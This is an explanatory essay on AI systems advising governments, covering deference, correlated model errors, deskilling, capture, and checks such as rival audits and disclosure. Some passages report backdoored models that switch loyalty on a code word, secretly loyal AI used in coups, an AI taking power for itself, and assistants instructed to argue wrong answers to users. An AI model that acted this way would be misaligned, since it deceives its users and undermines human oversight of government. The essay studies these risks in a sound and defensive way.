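Some of the best evidence on deference by real officials comes from bail judges in Kentucky, who decide whether an arrested person must put up money to leave jail before trial. They used a simple risk-scoring algorithm, not a language model. It already gave them each defendant's risk level (low, moderate or high) when a new policy in June 2011 added a recommendation not to require money from anyone at low or moderate risk. The risk calculation stayed the same, so Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, could separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction.

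Lenient decisions rose by 50 per cent for low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to high-risk ones, for whom the policy made no new recommendation. That figure overstates the recommendation's effect, because the policy also required judges to consider the risk levels, which they had previously used in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in cases near the line between moderate and high risk.

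Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation expects to share the blame if the defendant commits another crime. Experiments on public blame have found little sign that judges are blamed less in such cases, but the explanation only requires that they expect to be.

Before 2011 each judge decided how much risk was low enough for release. Afterwards, whoever wrote the policy influenced decisions across the state, and could have produced different recommendations from the same predictions by setting a different threshold. Similarly, an AI adviser that recommends widening a road probably has more influence over a mayor than one that supplies only the traffic forecasts.

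However, a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms using risk tools in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations. The first finding is compatible with Albright's result, since dropping money bail does not change the jail population if the defendant would have paid and gone home anyway.

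Judges can at least learn whether a defendant came back to court, but a minister who follows advice on pensions may wait twenty years to find out whether it was right. People seem to need such feedback to judge an adviser. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for, and mainly compared people whose assistant always argued for the right answer with people whose assistant always argued for the wrong one.

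Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation followed the reliable assistant 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 21 per cent. Those who never saw the correct answers followed the always-wrong assistant 48 per cent of the time and the always-right one 38 per cent. Jones and colleagues conclude that, without feedback, a good record gave an assistant no advantage.

Feedback didn't fully protect people either. In one experiment, participants had just seen the assistant argue for four wrong answers in a row, yet it still persuaded 61 per cent of them on a fifth question that they had felt unsure about. They could tell that it was often wrong, but not whether it was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead them. A minister whose adviser had been captured by a narrow interest would face the same difficulty.

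The participants in that experiment were psychology students, and their conversations averaged little more than a minute. Officials have more time, and colleagues who may know the subject. But as Jones and colleagues point out, political questions may never be decisively resolved, so officials may get even less feedback than the students did.

### Many advisers with the same mistakes

Suppose the mayor puts a yes-or-no question to five advisers, each of whom is right 80 per cent of the time. If they err independently, the majority is right about 94 per cent of the time (about 20 per cent for exactly three being right, 41 for four and 33 for all five). If the five are copies of one adviser and always give the same answer, the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time, the same as a single adviser.

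| Five advisers, each right 80% of the time | Chance that the majority is right | Chance that they are right if all five agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 94% | 99.9% |
| Identical copies | 80% | 80% |

The last column matters most to a cabinet with 32 AI advisers. If all 32 are copies of the same system, their agreement adds nothing to the advice of one, although unanimous agreement among independent advisers would be close to proof.

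Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on several that behave alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models behave alike by comparing hundreds of them on multiple-choice questions. In one set of questions, each with three wrong options, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. The more accurate two models were, the more similar their errors were, even when different companies had built them. A government that moves all its AI advisers to more accurate models may therefore get fewer mistakes, but the advisers will share more of those that remain.

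In October 2026, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reported that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time, an even higher figure. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the others often outvoted it.

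*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) expressed this overlap as a number of effective votes. In its formula, k advisers whose errors have an average correlation of r are worth as much as k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent advisers. Kohli asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent votes. By the same measure, human judges' votes were worth between four and six, depending on the set of questions. When all nine models agreed, they were right only 91 per cent of the time.

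With that correlation, the UAE's 32 advisors would be worth about 2.4 independent ones. They may be worth less if they are all copies of one model. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies forecast about as well as 1.4 independent forecasters. With the same correlation between copies, 32 would do barely better.

Different models also make similar errors when forecasting real events. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared the forecasts of older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Spiro found no sign that the models had passed their biases on to human forecasters, but the test was too small to detect a modest effect. Those forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so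 they had little reason to copy the models' forecasts.

Models can share priorities as well as mistakes. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, 2026) asked four models to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve areas. On average, the models gave pensions about 15 per cent, compared with 40 to 45 per cent in real European social budgets, and housing about four times its usual share. The two most similar models were the American model Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek, so buying models from different countries would not have guaranteed different advice.

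The comparison with real budgets is loose, because the twelve areas included education, justice and the environment, which the reference figures leave out. A government may also have good reasons to spend less on pensions than it does now. But a minister who consulted all four models might have taken their agreement as evidence for spending less on pensions, when it could equally have come from similar training.

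Researchers dispute how much of this resemblance counts as monoculture. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the question sets Kim and colleagues had used, allowing for some questions being harder than others. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, because models tend to fail together on hard questions. But Jo and colleagues also note that some questions may only look hard because nearly all the models think alike and share the same blind spots. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) makes a related objection to the claim that models' creative writing is converging, arguing that answers to the same prompt will resemble each other anyway.

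A minister faces the same practical problem under either explanation, because if every adviser fails on the hard questions, a majority vote fails on them too. Kohli's main test also measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about the answer, and found that it explained less than a seventh of the shortfall.

Shared errors can concentrate power because an applicant wrongly rejected by one institution may be rejected by all the others too. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interviewed the quarter of applicants that a language model ranked highest. Even with 20 employers using randomly chosen models, about a fifth of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3 per cent if the employers had picked applicants at random. Some of the excluded applicants were weaker, so shared errors don't explain the whole difference. But a charity with an unusual plan for homeless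 people could likewise be turned down by every ministry and council it approached if they all used a similar model. The model's developer would then have more influence over the plan than any single official.

### Staff who can no longer check the work

Suppose the city's transport office has six analysts. An AI system now does their modelling in a day, so the city doesn't replace analysts who leave. Five years later two are left, and neither has ever built a traffic model. They can check the system's arithmetic but not its assumptions. If the supplier doubles its price, or replaces the model with one whose advice favours roads, the city would have to rebuild the office before it could refuse.

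In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) use "failure by success" to describe a process in which early gains in efficiency encourage wider use of AI, which makes the work harder to assess, challenge and take back. A government that has lost its own experts has less bargaining power. It may have to accept whatever a few suppliers offer, rather than setting the terms as the usual theory of delegation assumes.

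Wuttke and colleagues gave 1,198 people in the UK descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions. Those who read that AI was improving routine work trusted the government more than those who read about human officials, by 3.7 to 3.2 on a seven-point scale, but felt less in control. Others read about the same benefits, followed by a warning that the state would lose human expertise and become dependent on AI. They trusted the government less than those who read about human officials, and 82 per cent felt a loss of control, compared with 45 per cent.

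The experiment shows that people dislike this kind of dependence when someone describes it to them. It doesn't show that ministries lose skills, which would require following their staff for years. The main reason to expect this loss is the common observation that people get worse at work they stop doing. Deloitte's false references came to light because an academic knew the field, and there will be fewer such people if nobody needs to learn the subject.

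Governments were buying analysis from consultancies long before language models existed. A ministry that uses AI to bring some of that work back in-house might become more skilled, provided its staff do enough of the analysis to understand it.

### Leaders who need fewer people

A leader who needs several hundred analysts, lawyers and officials to prepare a policy has to keep most of them willing to work on it, but has far fewer people to persuade if twenty people and an AI system can do the same work.

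Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this argument to the whole state in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that governments serve their people largely because they depend on them for taxes, labour and soldiers. For example, the need for educated workers and motivated soldiers gave states a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues expect that other states would become less responsive in the same way if AI systems did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue.

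Advice is one part of this process. Politicians would still make decisions in name, but would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. There are sensible reasons for each step. The systems are fast, they don't take bribes or build power bases of their own, and rival countries are using them. People would keep voting, but the real choices would become too complex for them, or even for politicians, to follow.

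*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that such scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress. The comparison with oil states also has limits. Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. A government that uses AI only for advice depends on taxpayers and soldiers as much as before. The argument becomes much stronger if AI also replaces most workers and police.

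That scenario doesn't require anyone to want more power, but *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers what could happen if someone does. People planning a coup have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and AI could replace many of them. Davidson and colleagues describe three dangers. A head of state could deploy AI systems that are loyal to them personally, someone could secretly build loyalty to themselves into a system that others will use, or a small group could keep the most powerful AI capabilities to itself.

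The last of these is closest to policy advice. A prime minister with exclusive access to an AI system that is brilliant at political strategy could ask it to find gaps in the election law, draft an emergency decree and predict which judges would object. A human lawyer given those tasks might warn the opposition.

But even with AI advice, a plotter needs many people to obey as long as people staff the army, the police and the courts. The advantage also shrinks if rivals have systems that are nearly as good, because they could anticipate the plan. A commenter on the report, on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that plotters would have to trust their AI so completely that it could easily take power for itself. That risk might deter a cautious plotter, but it adds to the danger from anyone reckless enough to ignore it.

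Shulman, who made the case for AI policy advice, was also concerned that a society could use AI to lock in its values. Governments have often dropped bad ideas because leaders died, officials changed their minds or a new generation disagreed. But people can keep running unchanged copies of an AI adviser for as long as they choose. If the city's system counts every euro equally, and later systems are trained on its recommendations, residents in 2050 could still be living with a weighting that a few officials chose in 2026. If the same system also taught their children and summarised their news, fewer of them might question that weighting.

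Constitutions and religions have also preserved values for centuries, and a new government with the authority to rewrite software can do so quickly. Lock-in therefore requires a group that can stop its successors from making changes. It also requires AI systems that reliably keep the values they were given, which developers can't yet guarantee. A government might still cause a milder form of lock-in by accident, because nobody remembers that someone chose the weights.

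### When cheap analysis spreads power

A leader's opponents can also buy cheap AI analysis, and they often have more to gain from it. Suppose city hall has 20 analysts and the opposition councillors have one. AI narrows that gap if it supplies the same amount of work to anyone who subscribes, but not if it multiplies the staff each side already has.

| | City hall's capacity, in analysts | Opposition's capacity, in analysts | City hall's advantage |
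|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 20 | 1 | 20 to 1 |
| AI makes each analyst five times as productive | 100 | 5 | 20 to 1 |
| AI does the work of 50 analysts for any subscriber | 70 | 51 | 1.4 to 1 |

In the last row, the opposition could redo the mayor's road study with different assumptions before the council votes. A parliamentary committee could test a minister's forecast. A small country with ten trade officials could examine every clause of a treaty drafted by a larger country's hundreds of lawyers. Someone who has lost a benefit could find out whether the decision followed the rules and how to appeal. Even if the ratio between the two sides stays at 20 to 1, as in the middle row, five analysts may catch an error that one would have missed.

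Wide access has its own risks. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) considers AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of decision. The paper builds on the idea that free societies survive in a "narrow corridor" between a state that dominates its people and one too weak to govern them. Such AI could push a country out of the corridor by giving the state far more power to watch and control people, or by giving private groups enough power to undermine the state. In the city, for example, every business on the route of a new bus lane might use AI to file a 300-page legal objection, and the council might never manage to build anything.

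There is little direct evidence yet on which effect is stronger. Some early tools, such as Policy Atlas and Parlex in Britain, have gone to the executive first. Citizens have general-purpose chatbots, but in a British study these increased people's political knowledge only about as much as searching the internet did.

The balance depends heavily on who has the data. The opposition's extra capacity helps little if city hall keeps the passenger counts secret, and an AI subscription doesn't give a member of parliament access to Cabinet papers. The table's last row no longer applies if the best systems cost far more to run than ordinary ones, or if developers offer them only to governments. If the opposition uses the same model as the mayor, it may repeat the mayor's mistakes, so having rival advisers helps only if the advisers differ.

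Opponents also need a way to act on what they find. A parliament that can demand documents and reject a budget can use a good analysis to change policy, but even with the better model, a parliament that meets only to approve the cabinet's decisions can do little.

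## How much weight a recommendation deserves and which checks raise it

A recommendation from a system that someone may have captured is still evidence, but it is weaker than it looks. A simple model shows how quickly it weakens, though the numbers are only illustrative because nobody has measured them for a real policy adviser.

Suppose an honest system recommends a policy 90 per cent of the time if the policy is good and 10 per cent of the time if it is bad. There is also a probability, c, that someone has captured the system, in which case it recommends the policy whatever the evidence says. A recommendation then multiplies the odds that the policy is good by

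[c + 0.9(1 − c)] / [c + 0.1(1 − c)].

The expression before the slash is the chance of a recommendation if the policy is good, and the expression after it is the chance if the policy is bad. The table starts from even odds that the policy is good.

| Chance of capture (c) | A recommendation multiplies the odds by | Chance that the policy is good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 77% |
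| 0.5 | 1.7 | 63% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |

Whether 77 per cent is enough depends on how much harm a bad policy would do compared with the benefit of a good one. If the harm would be three times the benefit, adopting the policy does more good than harm on average only when the chance that it is good is above 75 per cent. In that case, a recommendation justifies adoption only if c is below about 0.23. Residents can rarely estimate c exactly, but they may be able to judge whether capture is more or less likely than one in four.

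The starting odds matter too. If only one in five proposals of this kind turns out well, a recommendation made when c is 0.2 raises the chance from 20 to 45 per cent. Even a recommendation from a system that nobody could have captured would raise it only to 69 per cent.

Advice against the controller's interest deserves the same weight however likely capture seemed beforehand. Suppose a road-building firm owns the system, and the system advises against widening a road. A captured system would never do that, so the advice must be honest. If c is the chance of capture, the chance of getting this advice is 0.1(1 − c) if widening is good and 0.9(1 − c) if it is bad. The (1 − c) cancels out, so the chance that widening is good falls from 50 to 10 per cent.

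This works only if residents know what the controller wants. A firm could also let its system reject a few minor projects so that people trust it when it recommends a big one.

### Advisers whose aims differ slightly

Many controllers want something only slightly different from what the public wants, a case the capture model leaves out because it treats a system as either honest or useless. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much an adviser can credibly tell a listener whose goals differ slightly from the adviser's own.

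Suppose the right amount to spend on the road could be anything from nothing to €100 million, with every amount equally likely. Only the adviser knows the right amount, and whatever it is, the adviser wants to spend €10 million more. If the mayor believed exact figures, the adviser would inflate them, so the mayor can't rely on them.

Rough messages can still be credible. Here the adviser can say only whether the right amount is below or above €30 million, and the mayor spends the midpoint of the range, €15 million or €65 million. If the right amount is exactly €30 million, the adviser would like the mayor to spend €40 million, which is equally far from €15 million and €65 million. The adviser prefers the low message when the right amount is below €30 million and the high message when it is above, so the adviser gains nothing by lying.

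On a scale from 0 to 1, let b be the gap between what the adviser and the listener want. To keep the adviser honest at every boundary, each range has to be 4b wider than the one below it. With N ranges, the extra widths add up to 2N(N − 1)b, and they have to fit on a scale of length 1. So N different messages are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

A gap of 0.01 allows seven messages, a gap of 0.1 allows two, and with a gap of 0.25 or more the adviser can't credibly say anything. Dean's lecture notes, *Cheap Talk* (2017), derive the same limit. The general theorem holds, but its original proof contained errors, which Kono and Kandori corrected in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel* (2021).

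A precise figure from a biased adviser therefore deserves no more weight than a rough one. If the road firm's system estimates the best budget at €67.4 million, that is no more trustworthy than an estimate of about €67 million.

The result is partly pessimistic because it assumes that the adviser faces no penalty for a false message. Advisers have more reason to be accurate if someone will later compare their forecasts with what happened. Blume, Board and Kawamura's *Noisy talk* (2007) found that a little random error in the messages can make communication more informative. It also described earlier work in which several rounds of conversation do better than a single message.

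The result is optimistic in another respect, because it applies to a listener who knows how far, and in which direction, the adviser's aims differ from their own. A mayor who doesn't know who supplied the system or wrote its instructions can't correct for that difference.

### Undoing a policy or testing it first

The mayor could bring back bus fares within months, but couldn't restore houses demolished for the road. If a bad policy would do three times as much harm as a good one would do good, the threshold for adopting it is a 75 per cent chance that it is good. If ending the policy early would cut that harm to the size of the benefit, the threshold falls to 50 per cent. A policy whose recommendation has an even chance of capture has a 63 per cent chance of being good, which would then be enough for free buses but not for the road.

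Reversing a policy is often harder than it looks. After two years of free buses, some passengers will have sold their cars, and a mayor who brings back fares may lose their votes at the next election.

Testing a policy first changes the decision even more. Suppose a trial costs a tenth of what a good policy is worth, including the cost of the delay, and gives the right verdict 90 per cent of the time. The harm of a bad policy is again three times the benefit of a good one. With a 63 per cent chance that the policy is good, the average results, in units of that benefit, are:

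| Choice | Average result |
|---|---|
| Adopt at once | −0.47 |
| Reject | 0 |
| Run a trial and follow its verdict | +0.36 |

In this example, a trial is the best choice whenever the chance that the policy is good is between about 33 and 93 per cent. Every figure in the capture table falls in that range, whether the system is perfectly honest or completely captured. Where a cheap, informative trial is possible, a recommendation only has to be good enough to suggest what to test.

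Trials mainly correct wrong predictions, such as the Ministry of Justice's forecast for its probation reform, a reform it never piloted. But a controller who can't change the evidence can still choose the district, the outcome to measure and the trial's end date. Small trials also miss effects that appear only at full scale. A trial of free buses in one neighbourhood, for example, won't show whether free buses everywhere would push up rents.

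Some policies are too urgent or too large to test. A six-month pilot of ordering COVID-19 vaccines would have made little sense, and building half a road would not show whether drivers would like the finished one.

Governments could also test the adviser itself. OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* cites the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, on the "surprising lack of evidence" about how well AI tools work. A city could use AI analysis on a random half of its proposals and later compare how the two halves turned out. It would need many proposals to learn much, so this test suits routine decisions better than rare, important ones.

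### Rival systems audited by opposing parties

Suppose that each system has a 20 per cent chance of being captured, and that systems are captured and make honest mistakes independently of each other. The table gives the chance that the road is a good project after the systems recommend it, again starting from even odds.

| Who recommends the road | Chance that the road is good |
|---|---|
| One system | 77% |
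| The same system, asked twice | 80% |
| Two systems whose controllers both want the road | 92% |
| Two systems, one run by the road's supporters and one by its opponents | 97% |

Asking the same system twice adds little, even if we generously assume that its honest mistakes differ each time, because capture would affect both answers. Asking the opponents' system adds the most because recommending the road goes against its controllers' interest. In practice, systems with similar training make similar mistakes, so the last two figures are too high.

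Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, are less hopeful about advisers who want the same thing. They extended Crawford and Sobel's analysis to two experts who both know the truth and speak publicly in turn. If both want to spend more than the mayor does, the mayor learns no more from the two than from the less biased one alone. Their experts never make honest mistakes, so a second expert has none to catch. In the table, each system is probably honest but may be wrong, so a second opinion helps even when both controllers want the road.

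If the experts want to pull the mayor in opposite directions, consulting both usually helps, though if both are extremists, they reveal nothing. The published version of *A model of expertise* (2001) adds that letting opposed experts rebut each other may get them to reveal everything they know. So the city could let the opponents' system reply to the case for the road before the council votes.

More advisers are not always better, however. Park and Squintani (2025) model a leader who can consult a loyal adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. In some cases, the leader does better by leaving out the loyal adviser, because the biased one is then more truthful.

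In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman proposed that people trusted by each political side help build, train or audit rival AI systems. Computer scientists on the left and the right would separately train models to predict events, or start from an existing model. They would then use tools that examine the inside of a neural network to find out what the model represents as true, and compare their results.

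Shulman also warned that a developer could train a model to behave normally until it meets a particular code word, and then to serve someone else. He said that governments already can't find every flaw in a product like Windows, and that it is very hard to be sure a model from another company or country has no hidden trigger. The side with the better system may also refuse to let the other side inspect it closely, because its bargaining power comes from that system. A small opposition party would have the same problem with a government's model.

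The case for this check is still mostly theoretical, but a city can start with a weak version at once by letting the opposition choose its own AI system and ask it the same question the mayor asked.

### Publishing the questions, sources, weights and runs

A controller who has to publish everything that went into a recommendation finds it harder to ask a leading question, leave out a source or keep asking until the system gives the answer they want.

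The best evidence for this comes from scientific publishing. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that only about half of the studies in prestigious journals hold up when other researchers repeat them, often because the original researchers chose how to present the data after seeing them. Under a system called Registered Reports, a journal decides whether to accept a study based on its plan, before the results are known, and commits to publishing the results whatever they are. According to Shulman, these studies have held up about as well as they should.

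A mayor could do the same by publishing the question, the list of sources, the weights and the number of runs before the system starts. Shulman also described running all the reasonable versions of an analysis and reporting the spread of results. An AI system could recalculate the case for the road under 200 combinations of traffic forecasts and welfare weights in an afternoon. Residents would learn more from hearing that the road is the better option in 60 of them than from a single recommendation.

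The mayor's staff could get around the rule by trying twenty wordings on a personal account, then registering the one that gives the answer they want. A city could require staff to do all official work on a system that keeps its own log, but it would have to catch people who used something else.

Cabinets also have good reasons to keep some papers secret. A government could deposit the full log with an independent auditor and publish only a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the log that would change if anyone altered the log. When the papers become public years later, anyone could use the fingerprint to check that the log hasn't changed. The fingerprint can't show that the log was complete when the government deposited it.

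### What errors reveal when the system is secret

Suppliers and agencies often refuse to explain how a system works, saying that competitors would copy it or that people would learn to cheat it. Either reason may be true, but both are also convenient excuses for someone with a badly designed or slanted system. Two legal scholars have proposed testing such claims by starting from the system's mistakes.

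The system's operator would first have to disclose how often it errs, in which direction and for which groups. Disclosing these figures would not reveal trade secrets or help anyone cheat. If errors are rare for everybody, there is little sign that the system serves a private interest, and some secrecy about its design may be reasonable. If errors are common, or fall mainly on one group or in one direction, a court or regulator would presume that something is wrong. The operator would then have to justify the pattern or disclose more, to an oversight body if not to the public. An operator who has no error figures would fail this first requirement.

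The test was designed mainly for yes-or-no decisions about individuals, such as whether to interview a job applicant, but its authors extend it to language models by looking for errors that consistently go in one direction. Suppose a city compares its system's old forecasts with what happened, and finds that the system overestimated the benefits of ten road projects by an average of 25 per cent and underestimated those of ten bus projects by an average of 15 per cent. The average across all twenty is an overestimate of only 5 per cent, which hides a bias towards roads that could decide most choices between a road and a bus route.

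That pattern wouldn't prove capture, because an outdated traffic model could produce it as easily as a road builder's instructions. Either way, the mayor should stop relying on the comparison. The larger difficulty is that the test needs a record of outcomes. A city may have twenty finished transport projects, but few countries reform their pensions often enough to build up such a record.

### Working rules and a named official

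In July 2026 three South African researchers, Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, published five working rules for officials in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*. The rules are control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency.

Control means an office chooses its own model and data and can still do the work without the model. Rigour means treating everything the model writes as unverified until someone has checked it against the original sources. Fairness requires officials to find out which groups the model has left out or misrepresented and to look for evidence about them elsewhere. Transparency requires more disclosure as the model's role grows from polishing sentences to contributing substance.

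Staff who followed the rule on rigour would have caught the invented references in Deloitte's Australian report. The rule on control addresses the slower problem of offices losing their expertise. Fourie and colleagues set a good example of disclosure by listing what a language model did for their own paper, including writing the first draft of the summary table.

The paper reports no test of whether the principles lead to better policy, and governments don't have to adopt them. Checking references catches false evidence more reliably than missing evidence. The paper also recommends thinking of a language model as something like a calculator whose answers are plausible but not necessarily correct. The comparison is a useful warning about invented facts, but it could make officials less alert to a slant, because they don't usually suspect a calculator of favouring one side.

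Accountability requires a named person to answer for each decision that a model contributes to. This is the most direct check on agency laundering, because a mayor who must give their own reasons can't tell residents that "the system decided". It also gives courts and journalists someone to question.

Having to give reasons doesn't always make people think harder. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the psychological research in 1999 and concluded that this requirement works best when people know before forming an opinion that they will have to explain themselves, and don't know what their audience wants to hear. A minister who has already promised a policy to supporters is in nearly the opposite position, and will probably look for arguments to defend the policy.

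The official could write down a provisional view before reading the advice and then explain any change, which would make it harder to invent reasons that fit the recommendation. The official also needs the time, knowledge and authority to reject the advice. Without them, the official's main role is to take the blame for mistakes, as when a junior civil servant signs forty AI recommendations a day.

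### Public input

None of the checks so far can establish how much weight a government should give to a poor household's euro. The government has to ask people, and AI makes it possible for many more of them to answer in their own words.

The best-known tool is DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which drafts group statements. British participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. A city could use a similar tool to find out whether residents can agree on a weight, or at least on a range. The result would still depend on whom the city invited and which question it asked, and a participant might submit text designed to mislead the model.

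Agreement isn't always possible, so it also matters whether the losing side accepts the result. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested one way to encourage acceptance with 181 Americans. Participants voted on three proposals about work, such as a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. Some had first spent about 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. Some saw a chart that placed each interviewee by how much a model predicted they would support the proposal, and could click on people to hear recordings of their experiences. Everyone then learned that the vote had gone against them.

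People who saw the chart trusted the decision more, by 0.71 standard deviations, and felt they understood it better, by 0.77. That increase in trust would move someone from the middle of the group to above about three-quarters of it. Seeing the chart didn't measurably change people's views on the policies.

These figures are for people who hadn't done the interview. Among those who had, the chart raised trust by only about 0.2 standard deviations. The interview made people feel more heard, but Fulay and colleagues suggest it may also have made them more invested in the result and more disappointed to lose. A city that consults residents at length may therefore win less acceptance than it hopes.

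The most troubling part is that the researchers fixed the result. To make sure everyone lost, they chose which people each participant saw, so that the chart matched the announced outcome. A supporter of the higher minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and an opponent saw the reverse. The recordings were genuine, and one participant who had wondered whether the percentages were real became convinced after hearing their own voice.

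The researchers had a sound reason for this because they wanted to study people who had lost. But a moving display of real voices still raised trust in a decision that the participants could not change. A mayor could do the same by showing residents a selection of true stories about traffic jams. Public input is a check on the controller only if someone else chooses the participants, holds the full set of responses and can show how they affected the weights.

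### What AI companies ask of their own models

Two leading developers have published documents describing how their models should behave, and both documents are relevant to advice given to people in power. They aren't laws, and the companies can change them.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude not to help anyone gain or keep power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Claude should refuse such requests as a soldier or official might. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections and a free press can still restrain those involved, and whether they are acting openly. An absolute prohibition covers only the most extreme attempts to seize control, and Claude has to weigh requests in other cases.

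A model that followed this document should refuse to help a prime minister plan an unlawful emergency decree. It should still help a mayor write the best case for the road, because arguing for a project is ordinary politics. Most of the ways to steer advice described earlier would not trigger a refusal, because a selective list of sources or a leading question rarely looks like a seizure of power. Anthropic also says some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution, which matters to a government that buys one.

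OpenAI reorganised its equivalent, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The foundation is faithfulness, which means a model should serve what people value, within limits set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight. People's instructions are normally the best guide to what they value. A 2025 version also ruled out using the models for large-scale manipulation or to erode participation in civic life.

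For policy advice, it matters whose intent the model follows, because the mayor gives the instructions but the residents live with the result. Honesty and respect for human agency might lead a model to tell the mayor that the buses rank first under the residents' weights, but those values don't let residents see that answer if the mayor keeps it private.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act covers decisions about individuals more fully than advice on policy. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing whether a person qualifies for public benefits and trying to influence how people vote. A program that decided which residents could have a free bus pass would probably be on the list, but one that advised the mayor to abolish the passes probably would not, although its advice would affect everyone who had one. The Act also excludes systems used only for defence or national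 security. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply from August 2026.

Other parts of the Act are more relevant to policy advice. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training material. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform people about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A ministry can therefore publish an AI-written report without a label if it has an official check the report and takes editorial responsibility for it.

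A July 2025 executive order directed US federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB), gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to require this in contracts and to let staff report answers that break the rules. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB decides otherwise.

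Government Executive (2025) quotes the truth-seeking principle, under which models must "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* reports that the neutrality principle forbids developers to deliberately build in political judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A system that applied published welfare weights would seem to fit that exception. Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reports that companies that want federal contracts must also measure their models' political bias and disclose the results.

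Agencies have been putting the principles into practice. The Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions in May, and the Pentagon followed in October (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, has its own AI contract rules. They took effect on 19 October and include some changes that industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had objected to parts of an earlier draft, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

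Parts of the American approach would improve policy advice. Advice is more useful to a minister when it includes the model's uncertainty, and outsiders can check published measurements of bias.

The main criticism is that a government that defines neutrality can use the definition to steer the advice it receives. The American order gives some grounds for this worry. It forbids agencies to buy models that contain "ideological biases or social agendas" and names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an example (Crowell & Moring, *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, 2025). The order thus takes a side in a dispute between the many Americans who regard diversity programmes as an ideological agenda and the many who regard them as a remedy for unfair treatment.

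Suppose an agency asks a model whether a scheme to recruit more women engineers has worked, and the best studies say it has. The truth-seeking principle should protect that answer. But the government, as the customer, decides whether the supplier has complied, and a supplier with a large contract at stake has a reason to make the model sound more doubtful than the evidence warrants. If the supplier sells the same model to everyone, people outside the government will get the more doubtful answer too. A later administration could keep the rule and name a different agenda.

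The rule is much narrower than China's because it applies only to what the government buys. Nobody appears to have measured whether it has changed any model's advice. Its disclosure requirement is easier to defend than its definition of neutrality. If companies had to publish their results on tests chosen jointly by rival parties, agencies could still avoid badly slanted models, and the party in office would have less power to decide what counts as neutral.
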